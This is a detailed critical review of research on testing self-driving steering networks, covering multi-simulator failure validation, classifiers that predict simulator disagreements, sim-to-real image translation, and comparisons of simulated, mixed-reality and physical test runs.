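Suppose a search in BeamNG finds 100 roads that cause failures. Of these, 63 also cause failures in Donkey, and 62 of those 63 cause failures in Udacity too. The validity rate for BeamNG alone is 62%. If a tester re-runs all 100 roads in Donkey and discards the 37 that pass, the validity rate rises to 62 out of 63, or 98%, but the tester has the same 62 valid failures.

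These invented numbers come very close to the reported 62% and 99% without any improvement in the search. In general,

P(fails in Donkey and Udacity | failed in BeamNG) = P(fails in Donkey | failed in BeamNG) × P(fails in Udacity | failed in BeamNG and Donkey)

The left side is the validity rate for BeamNG alone, and the last term is the rate after filtering with Donkey. The last term can't be smaller, so filtering one set of failures through a second simulator can't lower the validity rate.

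Digital siblings are a real example of such a filter. With BeamNG and Donkey, they reached 90% validity, not significantly different from MultiSim's 99% (p = 0.72), so most of the gain in validity from this pair doesn't require a joint search. But the joint search found significantly more valid failures than digital siblings with the same pair (p = 0.04). For the other two pairs, the counts did not differ significantly, so the abstract's claim that MultiSim finds 54% more valid failures than digital siblings is well supported for only one pair.

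Filtering alone can't explain MultiSim's 55% validity rate with BeamNG and Udacity, because filtering BeamNG's failures through Udacity could not have lowered the rate below BeamNG's 62%. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.77). The joint search may also have moved towards roads that are hard in those two simulators and easier in Donkey. The researchers had to run BeamNG and Udacity on different computers, which may have contributed too.

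### An easy check?

The 99% figure also depends on which simulator was used for the check. Sorokin and colleagues suggest that the Udacity car's limited steering explains why so many failures occurred only in Udacity, and why that simulator looked more reliable for checking failures than as part of a search.

However, if the Udacity car fails on most roads with sharp bends, almost any failure from the other two simulators will recur there, and the recurrence is weak evidence about the network. Judging this requires knowing how often DAVE-2 fails in Udacity on roads of similar curvature that it passed in BeamNG and Donkey. The 99% recurrence would be impressive if that rate were 20%, but the check would add very little if it were 90%. The validation re-ran only failures, so it didn't measure this rate. DAVE-2 did pass in Udacity on the example road where it failed in the other two, so Udacity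 is not always the harder simulator.

### Valid failures found and time spent

A high validity rate is of limited use if a method finds few failures. For DAVE-2, MultiSim with BeamNG and Donkey found an average of 23 valid failures per search. This isn't significantly different from the averages for Udacity, BeamNG or Donkey alone (p = 1.00, 0.85 and 0.83), and Udacity alone had the highest average. MultiSim with BeamNG and Udacity found significantly fewer valid failures than searches with either simulator alone.

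The test is not very sensitive, though. The count for BeamNG and Donkey had a standard deviation of 13 over ten searches. If the other methods varied as much, a difference of fewer than about 12 valid failures would be hard to detect.

The best pair gives a tester fewer failures to discard. To end up with 23 valid failures, a tester would have to check about 37 from BeamNG, where 62% are valid, 50 from Donkey, or 23 or 24 from MultiSim. This matters most when the next step is expensive, such as testing on a physical car, provided that failures shared by simulators are also more likely to recur on the car. The study had no physical runs to test that.

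Running every road twice also slows the search. The next table shows how much of its budget each method used before finding its first valid failure for DAVE-2.

| | Share of the search budget |
|---|---|
| Donkey alone | 22% |
| Udacity alone | 23% |
| BeamNG alone | 26% |
| MultiSim, Udacity and Donkey | 35% |
| MultiSim, BeamNG and Donkey | 40% |
| MultiSim, BeamNG and Udacity | 56% |

For the best pair, 40% of six hours is about 2.4 hours, compared with 1.3 hours for Donkey alone. Every pair was slower on average than every single simulator, and several of the differences are statistically significant, so Sorokin and colleagues are generous in describing MultiSim's efficiency as comparable to that of a single simulator. In one passage they also describe Udacity and Donkey together as faster than either alone, which contradicts their own figures.

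However, the comparison is unfair to MultiSim in one respect. The comparison records when a search found its first valid failure, rather than when a tester could have known the failure was valid. A tester using only Donkey has a list of failures after 1.3 hours but can't tell which ones will recur.

The times for digital siblings are harder to interpret. Suppose the two separate searches try A and B roads. Both searches finish before the re-runs start, so Sorokin and colleagues count a failure on road number a of the first search as found after A + B + a runs. Re-running all the roads brings the total to 2A + 2B runs. The first valid failure therefore can't appear before 50% of the total, yet the reported averages for two of the three pairs are 40% and 34%. The researchers must have divided by something other than the total number of runs.

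### A vision transformer and TCP

The best pair for DAVE-2 was not the best for every network. Sorokin and colleagues also tested a vision transformer, which divides the camera image into patches and learns which patches to relate to one another. They trained it on about twice as many images as they used for DAVE-2, 120,000 in total. The third system, TCP, combines the camera image with planned waypoints, which are points along the route that a controller supplies. The waypoints give TCP information about the road ahead that a network using only images has to infer. TCP outputs a throttle value as well as a steering command.

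For the vision transformer, BeamNG and Donkey again had the highest validity rate, at 98%. For TCP, the same pair reached only about 26%, while BeamNG and Udacity reached 80%. TCP failed less often than the other two networks, so its rates are based on few failures. The six searches with BeamNG and Donkey found an average of only four valid TCP failures each, with a standard deviation of almost five.

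Sorokin and colleagues suggest that pairing BeamNG with Donkey exposes faults in control because their physics differ, while pairing BeamNG with Udacity exposes faults in perception because their graphics differ. But Donkey and Udacity share an engine and a type of physics, and BeamNG uses a different engine and a different type of physics. The suggestion therefore doesn't explain why physics should matter in one pair and graphics in the other.

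The rates may differ partly because each set of failures was checked in a different simulator. TCP's failures in BeamNG and Donkey were checked in Udacity, and those in BeamNG and Udacity were checked in Donkey. The rates would differ if TCP drove better in Udacity than in Donkey. Comparing TCP's failure rates on the same roads in all three simulators would test this.

An engineer with a new network can't know in advance which pair of simulators to use. Finding out requires a third simulator, which the engineer could include in the search, since MultiSim allows more than two. Sorokin and colleagues recommend an odd number so that there is always a majority, and suggest running the simulators in parallel to save time. A majority rule would be looser than the present one, which requires a failure to occur in every simulator.

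### Predicting disagreements

Many of the roads in a MultiSim search fail in one simulator and pass in the other. Each of these roads takes two runs but never reaches the final list. Sorokin and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict from a road's shape whether it would fail in only one of the two simulators, BeamNG and Donkey. If the predicted probability is above 70%, MultiSim discards the road without running it.

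The training data came from five ordinary searches and five modified ones that looked for large gaps instead of small ones. For DAVE-2, this gave 580 roads with the same verdict in both simulators and 572 with different verdicts. The researchers compared five types of classifier, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was the best for all three networks. Its F1 score was 0.83 for DAVE-2, 0.74 for the vision transformer and 0.78 for TCP. This score is high only if the classifier finds most of the disagreements and most of the disagreements it predicts are real.

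These scores come from data in which the simulators disagree on half the roads, and that share may be different in a real search. Suppose only 20 of 100 new roads would produce a disagreement and the classifier is right 83% of the time for both kinds of road. It would flag about 17 of the 20 disagreements, but also about 14 of the 80 roads on which the simulators agree. Nearly half of the discarded roads would be worth running, and some of them could be valid failures. The 70% threshold should reduce this loss but let more disagreements through.

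The researchers then repeated the searches in BeamNG and Donkey with the classifier switched on.

| | Without prediction | With prediction |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid failures per search** | | |
| DAVE-2 | 23.0 | 25.3 |
| Vision transformer | 15.5 | 15.8 |
| TCP | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| **Validity rate** | | |
| DAVE-2 | 98.5% | 92.9% |
| Vision transformer | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| TCP | 25.9% | 44.3% |
| **Budget used before the first valid failure** | | |
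| DAVE-2 | 39.7% | 34.0% |
| Vision transformer | 34.2% | 43% |
| TCP | 40.6% | 39.8% |

Sorokin and colleagues report that prediction raised both the number of valid failures and the validity rate by about 38% on average. That figure is correct for the number of valid failures, but nearly all of the average increase comes from TCP, where the count doubled from a very low base. The count rose by 10% for DAVE-2 and 2% for the vision transformer. The validity rate rose by only about 22% on average in relative terms, entirely because of TCP. For DAVE-2, the validity rate fell by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.046), while the increase in valid failures was not significant (p = 0.76).

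Oddly, discarding predicted disagreements lowered the validity rate. This may be because the classifier was trained only on data from BeamNG and Donkey, while Udacity is used to check whether a failure is valid. The classifier also saves simulations, which lets the search try more roads, some of which may cause failures specific to BeamNG and Donkey.

A clearer benefit is that the results vary less between searches. The standard deviation of the number of valid failures fell from 13.1 to 7.3 for DAVE-2 and from 8.3 to 2.0 for the vision transformer. An engineer with time for only one search would be less likely to end up with very few failures.

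Prediction saves little time once training is included. For DAVE-2, the first valid failure came about 20 minutes earlier with prediction, or 5.7% of a six-hour search, and that difference could be due to chance. If the five extra training searches also took six hours each, training took 30 hours, and it would take almost 90 later searches to save that much time.

### Roads at the limit of what a network can handle

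In the feature maps, the disagreements the classifier predicts lie between the cells where the network fails and the cells where it passes. Sorokin and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier works well. This pattern is at least what one would expect, since near the failure limit even a small difference in driving changes whether the network passes or fails.

Many disagreements may therefore reflect small differences in driving, or just flakiness, and not a simulator that gets something badly wrong.

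This is a problem for testers who are looking for that limit. DeepJanus, an earlier test generator by Riccio and Tonella, searches for roads at the edge of what a network can handle. Such roads show where safe driving ends and how far retraining has moved that point. MultiSim with prediction would tend to discard these roads before running them. Without prediction, many would still fail the final filter or the five repeats. On most of the roads that survive, the network fails by a wide margin. These roads are good evidence that a failure is repeatable, but they can't be used to learn much about how sharp a bend the network can manage.

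For tests near the limit, reporting XTE and the failure rate over repeated runs in each simulator makes more sense. A road where the car fails in three of ten runs in BeamNG and six of ten in Donkey is informative about the limit, although it would count as invalid under the five-out-of-five rule.

### What happened on particular roads

Sorokin and colleagues also watched some of the runs on which the simulators disagreed, and noticed a few recurring situations.

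One kind of failure involved short road segments. In BeamNG, DAVE-2 sometimes moved into the left lane when a segment shorter than 15 metres led into a left turn, and it stayed there until the run counted as a failure. In Donkey, it kept to the right lane on the same road. The researchers think that the next segment was already visible in the image and that the network treated the shortcut as the continuation of its lane. In Donkey and Udacity, where a short, sharp left turn came just before a sharp right turn, TCP similarly skipped the left turn and drove straight towards the road beyond.

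In BeamNG, all three networks also often changed to the left lane in the second-to-last segment after a sharp curve. This did not happen in Donkey or Udacity. The road stops after the last segment, and the networks may have been reacting to how BeamNG draws its end. If so, the failure is an artifact of the test, because real roads rarely stop abruptly. Adding 50 metres of road beyond the finish would test this explanation.

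Differences in steering range could explain other disagreements. In the simplest model of a car, the front wheels must turn by an angle δ to follow a bend of radius R, where tan δ = L/R and L is the distance between the axles. If L is 2.6 metres, a bend with a radius of 5 metres requires about 27 degrees and one with a radius of 4 metres requires about 33. A simulated car whose wheels turn at most 30 degrees can follow the first bend but not the second, even if the network gives perfect commands. Sorokin and colleagues therefore recommend that test descriptions include the vehicle's characteristics.

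These are observations of individual runs, and the researchers did not vary one factor at a time to confirm a cause. They suggest collecting many examples with the version of MultiSim that searches for disagreements, then fitting decision rules to find what the roads have in common. A rule such as "segment shorter than 15 metres, followed by a left turn" would be easy to test on new roads.

### Keeping the disagreements instead

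*SimFusion*, the follow-up from November 2026, chooses between a simple and a detailed simulator. When it predicts that the two will disagree on a test, it runs that test in the detailed simulator, whereas MultiSim discards it. SimFusion's approach suits tests near the limit better, since it uses the most computing time on the tests whose verdicts are least certain.

Sorokin and colleagues tested two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, on emergency braking for a pedestrian, a car cutting in, and a lane change on a multi-lane road, but not on lane keeping. They ran 592 scenarios in both a simple and a detailed simulator. The verdicts matched in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but a failure occurred in both simulators in only 1.7% of scenarios.

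Nearly all of the agreement therefore comes from scenarios that pass. The paper's precision and recall figures make it possible to reconstruct the full pass/fail tables, and Cohen's kappa works out at about 0.04 for the table with 78.5% agreement and −0.13 for the one with 62.3%. The simple simulators agreed with the detailed ones about as often as chance would produce, or less. (The paper attaches those precision and recall figures to the two systems the other way round, which doesn't affect this conclusion.)

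*SimFusion* still found 2.1 times as many failures in the detailed simulator as a search that used only that simulator for the same time. The paper attributes this to the predictor, but a control experiment suggests that the predictor explains only part of it. For FrenetiX, *SimFusion* averaged 44 failures per search, only 22% more than choosing between the simulators at random, which must therefore have averaged about 36. The detailed simulator alone averaged 16, so most of the improvement came from mixing a fast simulator with a slow one.

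The simple simulator also misses failures. The researchers ran a sample of tests that had passed there in the detailed simulator, and 20% failed in the emergency-braking scenario, as did 16% for FrenetiX. MultiSim's validation re-runs only failures, so it lacks this check. Re-running a sample of the roads that passed in BeamNG and Donkey would give a first estimate of how many failures the pair misses.

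## Making simulated images look like camera images

A network trained on camera images may fail in a simulator only because simulated images differ from camera images. Translating each simulated image into a pseudo-real one before it reaches the network should prevent these false alarms. Translation could also expose missed failures, if the simulator's clean, evenly lit images make the road easier to follow than camera images do.

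In the survey by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 76% of the 235 studies try to reduce the reality gap, mostly by making scenes, road users or sensor data more realistic. To find out whether image translation corrects the pass-or-fail verdicts of simulated tests, researchers would have to run each test with plain simulated images, with translated ones, and on a physical car. Many use an easier measure. *Effects of Sim2Real Image Translation on Lane Keeping Assist System* (2022), for example, reports how accurately a lane-detection network found the lane in translated images from CARLA.

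### How a translator can create or hide a failure

CycleGAN's training gives lane lines no special importance. Its round-trip penalty encourages the translators to keep the lines, but the first translator can almost erase a line and still incur little penalty if the second restores it from a faint trace. The steering network receives the first translator's output, in which the line is almost gone. It may then leave the lane in simulation on a road that the physical car would manage, causing a false alarm.

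A translator can also hide a failure. Suppose a simulated road has a worn stretch with no right-hand line, but every real image in the translator's training set shows complete lines. The translator may add the missing line, and the network would then stay in the lane on a stretch where a physical car might leave it.

Altering a simulated image sometimes changes the shape of the road. *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models* (Baresi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows a straight simulated road that turns left in the altered image. A network that steered correctly for the altered image would drive off the simulated road, and the test would count this as a failure.

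A single bad image rarely matters, because at 20 images per second and 30 km/h, the car travels about 40 centimetres before the next one arrives. A defect that recurs in every image of a particular bend is more dangerous.

### Camera images redrawn in the simulator's style

*Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2023) measures how much image translation changes a network's steering errors. The same three researchers had earlier compared the physical and simulated Donkey Cars. For this study, they drove the physical car by hand and recorded 31 sequences, 7,906 images in all. They then used CycleGAN to make these real images look simulated, whereas a tester needs to make simulated images look real. Each translated image kept the human driver's steering command as its label.

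The researchers tested two network designs, Autumn and Chauffeur, and trained one version of each on simulated images and another on real images. In this part of the study, they compared each network's steering errors on the real images in a sequence with its errors on the translated ones, without having the network drive.

| | Average errors differ by less than 0.1 (2.5°) | No statistically significant difference | Negligible effect size |
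|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn, trained on simulated images | 21 of 31 | 26 of 31 | 22 of 31 |
| Chauffeur, trained on simulated images | 31 of 31 | 21 of 31 | 27 of 31 |
| Autumn, trained on real images | 12 of 31 | 17 of 31 | 12 of 31 |
| Chauffeur, trained on real images | 28 of 31 | 24 of 31 | 29 of 31 |

The middle column (84%, 68%, 55% and 77%) gives the share of sequences where a statistical test found no significant difference. The paper calls these differences "negligible", but a test can also miss a difference because it has too little data. For Chauffeur trained on real images, none of the 24 non-significant results reached the researchers' target of 80% statistical power. The last column is a better guide to how similar the errors were, and there the result depends heavily on the network.

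The paper also reports an average difference of only 0.01 for Autumn trained on simulated images, although 10 of its 31 sequences differ by at least 0.1. If the average used absolute differences, those ten alone would bring it to at least 0.03, so positive and negative differences must have cancelled out.

Stocco and colleagues present image translation as an improvement on an earlier study by Haq and colleagues, which matched real road images with simulated ones from PreScan. When they reanalyzed that study's data, the difference in errors was large in 30 of 31 sequences for Autumn and 13 of 31 for Chauffeur. (The paper's text gives 24 for Chauffeur, which doesn't match its table.) After translation, no sequence had a large difference.

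The comparison is less favourable to translation than it looks, because each translated image was made from the real photograph and shows the same bend from the same position, whereas the PreScan images showed different roads. The smaller differences indicate that CycleGAN preserved most of what the networks use for steering, but not that an image rendered by the simulator would produce the same errors as a photograph from the same spot. Testing that would have required simulated images matched to the photographs, both plain and translated.

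### Which image scores follow the network's steering

Testers need some way to tell a good translation from a bad one. A common score is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which measures how closely two images match pixel by pixel:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the pixels, on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. Higher is better.

Suppose a translator erases a lane line 4 pixels wide and 100 pixels long from a 320 × 240 image, changing each of those 400 pixels by 100 levels. The MSE is about 52 and the PSNR is 31 decibels. If the translator instead makes the whole image 20 levels brighter, the MSE is 400 and the PSNR is 22 decibels. The image without its lane line scores much better, although it is far more likely to make a car leave the road.

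Other scores compare whole sets of images. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) uses an image-recognition network to extract features from two sets and measures how far apart the distributions of those features are. A set of translated images can therefore score well even if individual images show the wrong bend.

Lambertenghi and Stocco (2024), in *Assessing Quality Metrics for Neural Reality Gap Input Mitigation*, tested how well 13 such scores follow the behaviour of the steering network DAVE-2. They used 197 pairs of matching simulated and real Donkey Car images, and produced the pseudo-real versions with CycleGAN and pix2pix. Unlike CycleGAN, pix2pix learns from matched pairs. They compared each score with the network's steering error, its confidence, and the parts of the image that most influenced its steering command.

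General-purpose scores did not consistently follow the network's behaviour. The most consistent score was OC-TSS, which compares only the road. A segmentation network marks the road pixels in both images, and OC-TSS measures how similar the two marked areas are, from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical).

OC-TSS is well suited to detecting changes in a road's direction or width. It is probably much worse at detecting a missing centre line, at least in the version Baresi and colleagues later used, which labels every pixel as either road or background. The line lies inside the road, so erasing it may not change the area labelled as road.

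The study also used only recorded images, so it doesn't show which score predicts whether a car stays in its lane. The digital siblings experiment is a reason for caution, because translation brought the steering errors of two designs closer to the digital twin's but made their failures agree less.

### Diffusion models inside the test

Baresi and colleagues used translation during driving, but for a different purpose. They wanted to test conditions that the Udacity simulator doesn't offer, such as a desert or a dust storm. Their translators are diffusion models, which produce an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, guided by a text description. They compared three methods:

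- Instruction-editing redraws the whole image according to a command such as "change season to autumn".
- Inpainting copies the road from the simulator's image and repaints only the surroundings.
- Inpainting with refinement then reworks the whole picture, using the edges in the original image as a guide, so that road and surroundings fit together better.

A filter rejects any image with an OC-TSS below 0.9, and the diffusion model generates another. To check the filter, the researchers asked people whether pairs of original and altered images showed the same road. At least two-thirds of them agreed on 87 pairs.

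| | People judged the road unchanged | People judged the road changed |
|---|---|---|
| **Filter accepted the image** | 48 | 3 |
| **Filter rejected the image** | 16 | 20 |

The paper describes this as a false-positive rate of 3%, which is 3 of all 87 pairs. A tester would care more that 3 of the 51 accepted images (6%) showed a different road, and that the filter accepted 3 of the 23 bad images (13%). The filter also rejected 16 good images, which wastes time but doesn't distort the test.

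Four networks (DAVE-2, Chauffeur, Epoch and a vision transformer) then drove in nine conditions with each method, for a total of 108 runs of 2,000 simulation steps each. The cars left the road or hit something 600 times, compared with 31 times in the simulator's own weather and lighting conditions. The paper describes this as 20 times as many failures, but the totals may not be comparable, because each network drove 27 altered versions of the track, probably far more than the number of built-in conditions.

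| | Images rejected by the filter | Failures, DAVE-2 | Failures, vision transformer | Failures, all four networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-editing | 48% | 107 | 49 | 411 |
| Inpainting | under 1% | 12 | 33 | 97 |
| Inpainting with refinement | 12% | 4 | 46 | 92 |

More than two-thirds of the failures came from instruction-editing, which also produced the images people rated least realistic. Baresi and colleagues acknowledge that unrealistic images may have misled the networks. The instruction-edited images may also have differed more from the networks' training images, making them a harder but fair test. The vision transformer failed almost as often with refined images as with instruction-edited ones, so poor realism can't be the whole explanation.

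Without a physical run in a comparable desert or dust storm, nobody can say how many of the 600 failures are false alarms. The altered images do at least seem useful for training. After the researchers retrained the networks with them, failures and other misbehaviour in the simulator's own conditions fell by 35% on average, though some of that drop may be due to the extra training rather than the images.

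### Time per image

Diffusion models are far too slow to translate images while a car is driving. Baresi and colleagues therefore used knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns to imitate a large one. For each method and condition, they trained a CycleGAN on the diffusion images to make the same change much faster.

Amini and Nejati (2024) also measured translation times in *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images*. They compared CycleGAN, neural style transfer and their own translator, SAEVAE, on recorded images and on 100 roads in BeamNG. The table shows how far a car would travel at 30 km/h while waiting for one translated image. The two studies used different computers and image sizes, so small differences between their times mean little.

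| Translator | Time per image | Distance at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN trained by distillation (Baresi and colleagues) | 0.012 s | 0.1 m |
| SAEVAE (Amini and Nejati) | 0.05 s | 0.4 m |
| CycleGAN (Amini and Nejati) | 0.30 s | 2.5 m |
| Instruction-editing (Baresi and colleagues) | 0.89 s | 7.5 m |
| Inpainting (Baresi and colleagues) | 1.25 s | 10 m |
| Inpainting with refinement (Baresi and colleagues) | 2.17 s | 18 m |
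| Neural style transfer (Amini and Nejati) | 4.69 s | 39 m |

If the simulation kept running during translation, a slow translator would cause failures of its own, because the network would be steering by an old image. Baresi and colleagues avoid this by pausing the simulator until the new image is ready, so translation makes the test longer but doesn't delay the steering.

A run took 15.7 minutes without translation, 53 to 77 minutes with the diffusion models and 16 minutes with the distilled version. The distilled version added only 2%, partly because the original set-up was already slow, at 471 milliseconds per step. In a simulator that produces 20 images per second, a 12-millisecond translation would take up about a quarter of the time available for each image.

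Distillation also weakens a safeguard, because the faster distilled network redraws the entire image, including the road, which inpainting copies exactly. People checked the filter on images from the diffusion models, so the error rates they found may not apply to images from the distilled network.

Amini and Nejati found that translation increased the correlation between results on recorded images and results in simulated driving. Testers could therefore save time by using recorded images to decide which simulations to run. But the "real" lane-keeping images in the study came from the Udacity simulator's jungle track, so the translators were making one simulator look like another. The result doesn't show whether either simulator agrees with a physical car.

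### Comparisons with a physical car

*A Low-Cost, Open Platform for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Couto, Antonelo and Zipperer, 2026) describes a miniature car that drives on a printed mat of 3.2 × 2.8 metres, which is reproduced in the robot simulator Webots. The researchers used 2,559 matched pairs of simulated and real images to train a translator that makes simulated images look like camera images. When a network trained on real images drove in the simulator, translation cut its average distance from the ideal route from 28.0 to 13.1 centimetres.

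On the physical mat, the team's smaller network strayed 6.1 centimetres from its route on average. If the network in the translation test would have driven about as well there, translating the images closed roughly two-thirds of the gap between the twin and the physical car. Even with translation, the twin strayed about twice as far from its route as the physical car did.

The camera's field of view made an even larger difference. In the twin, the network strayed 35.6 centimetres with the 58-degree lens that the team had calibrated and 3.3 centimetres with a 120-degree lens. The wide lens brought the twin's result closer to the physical car's, even though it matched the calibrated camera less well. A simulator can therefore produce about the right error for the wrong reason, and a translator that changes only colours and textures would not reveal this.

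Couto and colleagues compared three translators by how well the network drove in the twin. This is more relevant than an image score, but it is biased toward translators that hide failures. If the physical car would fail on some bend, an accurate translator should make the simulated car fail there too, and a tester who picks the translator that gives the best driving would reject it. Biagiola and colleagues took a similar risk when they chose their CycleGANs by visual quality and treated the network's ability to drive as implicit validation.

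The other study rebuilds a real street instead of translating images of an invented one. For *Cam2Sim*, Jannussi, Lambertenghi and colleagues (2026) recorded a 450-metre residential street in Munich from a Volkswagen Passat and reconstructed its road and parked cars in CARLA. They then used Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many soft, coloured blobs in 3D space. A program adjusts the blobs until they reproduce the recorded photographs, and can then draw the scene from nearby positions the camera never occupied.

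The same DAVE-2 steered the Passat and both simulated versions at 20 km/h, three times each.

| | Physical car | CARLA with reconstructed images | CARLA with its own images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Share of the street completed | 100% | 100% | 20% to 23% |
| Time outside the physical car's driving corridor | 0% | 67% | not reported |
| Average steering jitter | 1.17 rad/s | 0.87 rad/s | not reported |

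This is the clearest evidence that better images can remove false alarms. The two simulated versions shared the same road layout and vehicle, so the images are the most likely reason lane-keeping failed every time in one and never in the other. But the test covered only one street, and three runs there mainly show that the result is repeatable.

The driving matched less well than the verdicts did. The car with reconstructed images was outside the corridor for two-thirds of the route, by about half a metre on average. It also steered more smoothly than the Passat, much as the simulated Donkey Car had driven more smoothly than the physical one.

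The images' PSNR rose from 11.2 to 16.7 decibels, so a typical pixel still differed from the photograph by about 37 brightness levels out of 255, down from 70. FID improved much more, from 246 to 38. DAVE-2 could evidently complete the street without an exact match.

The experiment can't show whether reconstruction reduces missed failures, because the physical car never failed. A renderer that made every road easy would have scored the same. Reconstruction may also be least reliable when a failure begins, because once the car leaves its lane, the renderer has to produce views from places far from the recorded route. Jannussi and colleagues could test this by including a street, or a network, on which the Passat's safety driver has to intervene.

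### What translation leaves unchanged

Even perfect image translation doesn't correct errors in how the simulated car moves, such as wheels that turn too far, tyres that grip too well or a motor that responds too quickly.

For example, a simulator that pauses for each translated image leaves out a physical car's delay between taking an image and moving the wheels, unless the tester adds it. In the miniature car that Couto and colleagues built, this delay had a median of 59.5 milliseconds and exceeded 118.7 milliseconds in 5% of cases. At its maximum speed of 0.15 metres per second, the car moves less than 2 centimetres in 118.7 milliseconds. The same delay would matter more for the physical Donkey Car, which drove up to nine times as fast.

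Friction matters most when the altered image shows different weather. A car can follow a flat bend at speeds up to v = √(μgr), where μ is the friction coefficient, g is 9.8 m/s² and r is the radius. For a bend with a 10-metre radius, the limit is about 32 km/h on a typical dry road (μ = 0.8) and 16 km/h on packed snow (μ ≈ 0.2). If a translator adds snow to the road image but the simulator keeps the dry-road friction, the car can pass the test at 25 km/h even though it would slide off a real snowy road.

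Baresi and colleagues excluded snow and rain for this reason, but kept "winter" as one of their nine conditions. They also used the simulator's own physics instead of a generative video model that learns motion from recordings. Such recordings contain few crashes or cars leaving the road, so a model trained on them has little basis for predicting what happens when a steering network fails.

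## Separating the effects of images and vehicle motion: four ways to run the same test

When a simulated failure doesn't recur on a physical car, the cause may be the images, the way the car moves, or both. The one-track Donkey Car study could not separate these causes because its physical and simulated cars differed in both respects. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, ran the same driving tests in four modes that replace the simulated parts with real ones step by step.

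### What is real in each mode

Pure simulation and real-world driving are the two extremes. In vehicle-in-the-loop testing, a physical car moves while its sensor input comes from a simulator. In mixed reality, a physical car drives using real sensor data, and a program inserts simulated objects into that data.

| | Lane lines, floor and room | Obstacles | Motion of the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure simulation | simulated | simulated | simulated |
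| Vehicle-in-the-loop | simulated | simulated | real |
| Mixed reality | real | simulated | real |
| Real world | real | real | real |

The table applies only to this study. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey that names such as "vehicle-in-the-loop" don't specify which components are real. The mixed-reality mode, for instance, follows *Sim-on-Wheels* (2023), in which a full-size car drives among virtual road users. A tester could instead combine virtual lane lines with real obstacles.

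### From the car's position to its next command

The car is based on the Donkey Car and carries a camera and a depth sensor with a range of up to 5 metres. In the vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality modes, the test repeats the following loop:

1. Four motion-capture cameras track reflective markers on the car and measure its position and direction 100 times a second.
2. The Donkey simulator moves a virtual car to the same place. The simulator's own physics no longer affects where the car goes.
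3. The simulator draws the view from there. In vehicle-in-the-loop mode, the driving system receives this complete view. In mixed reality, the simulator draws only the obstacles, and a program lays them over the physical camera's image.
4. The driving system computes a command on a workstation.
5. The workstation sends the command to the car over Wi-Fi. The car moves, and the cameras measure its new position.

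The program combines the two images by computing each pixel as α × simulated + (1 − α) × real, where α is 1 on a solid virtual obstacle and 0 where there is none. For the depth sensor, it keeps the shorter of the two distances, so a virtual obstacle hides whatever is behind it.

The loop has to be fast, or the car will steer by an old view. Tracking takes about 10 milliseconds, drawing the view takes 12.5 and running the steering network takes 15, for a total of about 37.5 milliseconds before any Wi-Fi delay. At 0.6 metres per second, a typical speed in the study's motion tests, the car moves about 2 centimetres in that time. It receives a new command about every 50 milliseconds, or every 3 centimetres.

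The position measurements had an average error of 0.4 millimetres when the researchers tested them on two markers 240 millimetres apart. This is far smaller than the error of the position estimates in the one-track study.

### Two rooms, three obstacle scenarios and two driving systems

The main room is a 6 × 6 metre robotics lab with little in the background. Its track fits in a 4 × 4 metre square and has five right-hand and two left-hand bends, some of which require the car's full steering range. The track has white edge lines 10 centimetres wide and a dotted centre line. The other room is larger, triangular and visually cluttered. Its track is stadium-shaped, with edge lines 3 centimetres wide and no centre line, and the floor is a different colour.

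Lambertenghi and colleagues built virtual copies of both tracks and used photographs of the real floors as textures. They defined three scenarios with two obstacles each:

- In the easy scenario, both obstacles stand on straights in the main room, where the car can see them in good time.
- In the hard scenario, on the same track, one obstacle stands on a bend and the other immediately after it.
- In the new-room scenario, one obstacle stands on a straight and the other is partly hidden on a curve.

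One of the two driving systems is DAVE-2, a steering network that uses only the camera. The researchers trained it to follow the centre line and move aside for obstacles. The training data came from 50 real laps of the main room, which gave nearly 180,000 images, including mirrored copies. It contained no simulated images.

The other is a modular system that groups nearby points from the depth sensor into obstacles, plans a path around them and steers along that path. It gets its own position from the motion-capture cameras, or from the simulator in pure simulation, so it doesn't need to detect lane lines. Its results are relevant to obstacle avoidance and vehicle motion, but provide little evidence about whether a network can recognise a lane.

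### Failures in each mode

A run failed if the car left the lane or hit an obstacle. In the main room, the researchers drove the real car at least five times per scenario and continued until they had at least four successful runs. They then used the same number of runs in the other modes.

| Failed runs | Pure simulation | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Steering network** | | | | |
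| Easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| New room | 0 of 3 | not run | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| **Modular system** | | | | |
| Easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Hard | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| New room | 0 of 3 | not run | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Pure simulation predicted none of the real car's seven failures, which occurred in two combinations of system and scenario where pure simulation showed no failures. All five failures in pure simulation came from the steering network in the hard scenario, which the real car completed every time. For that same network, the simulator produced a false alarm in one room and missed a failure in the other, so simulated images aren't consistently harder or easier than real ones.

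Mixed-reality testing produced the same number of failures as real-world testing in all six combinations. In the hard scenario, the modular system hit an obstacle twice and left the lane twice in both modes. The collisions happened at the same place, and the lane departures happened at slightly different places. With vehicle-in-the-loop testing, the system hit the other obstacle once and left the lane once, in a different part of the track.

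Mixed reality had a large advantage, though, because the car, lines, floor and room were real and only the two obstacles were virtual. Without obstacles, this version of mixed reality would be identical to real-world driving. The match shows that virtual obstacles can replace physical ones, but it isn't enough to show that a simulator can substitute for a road.

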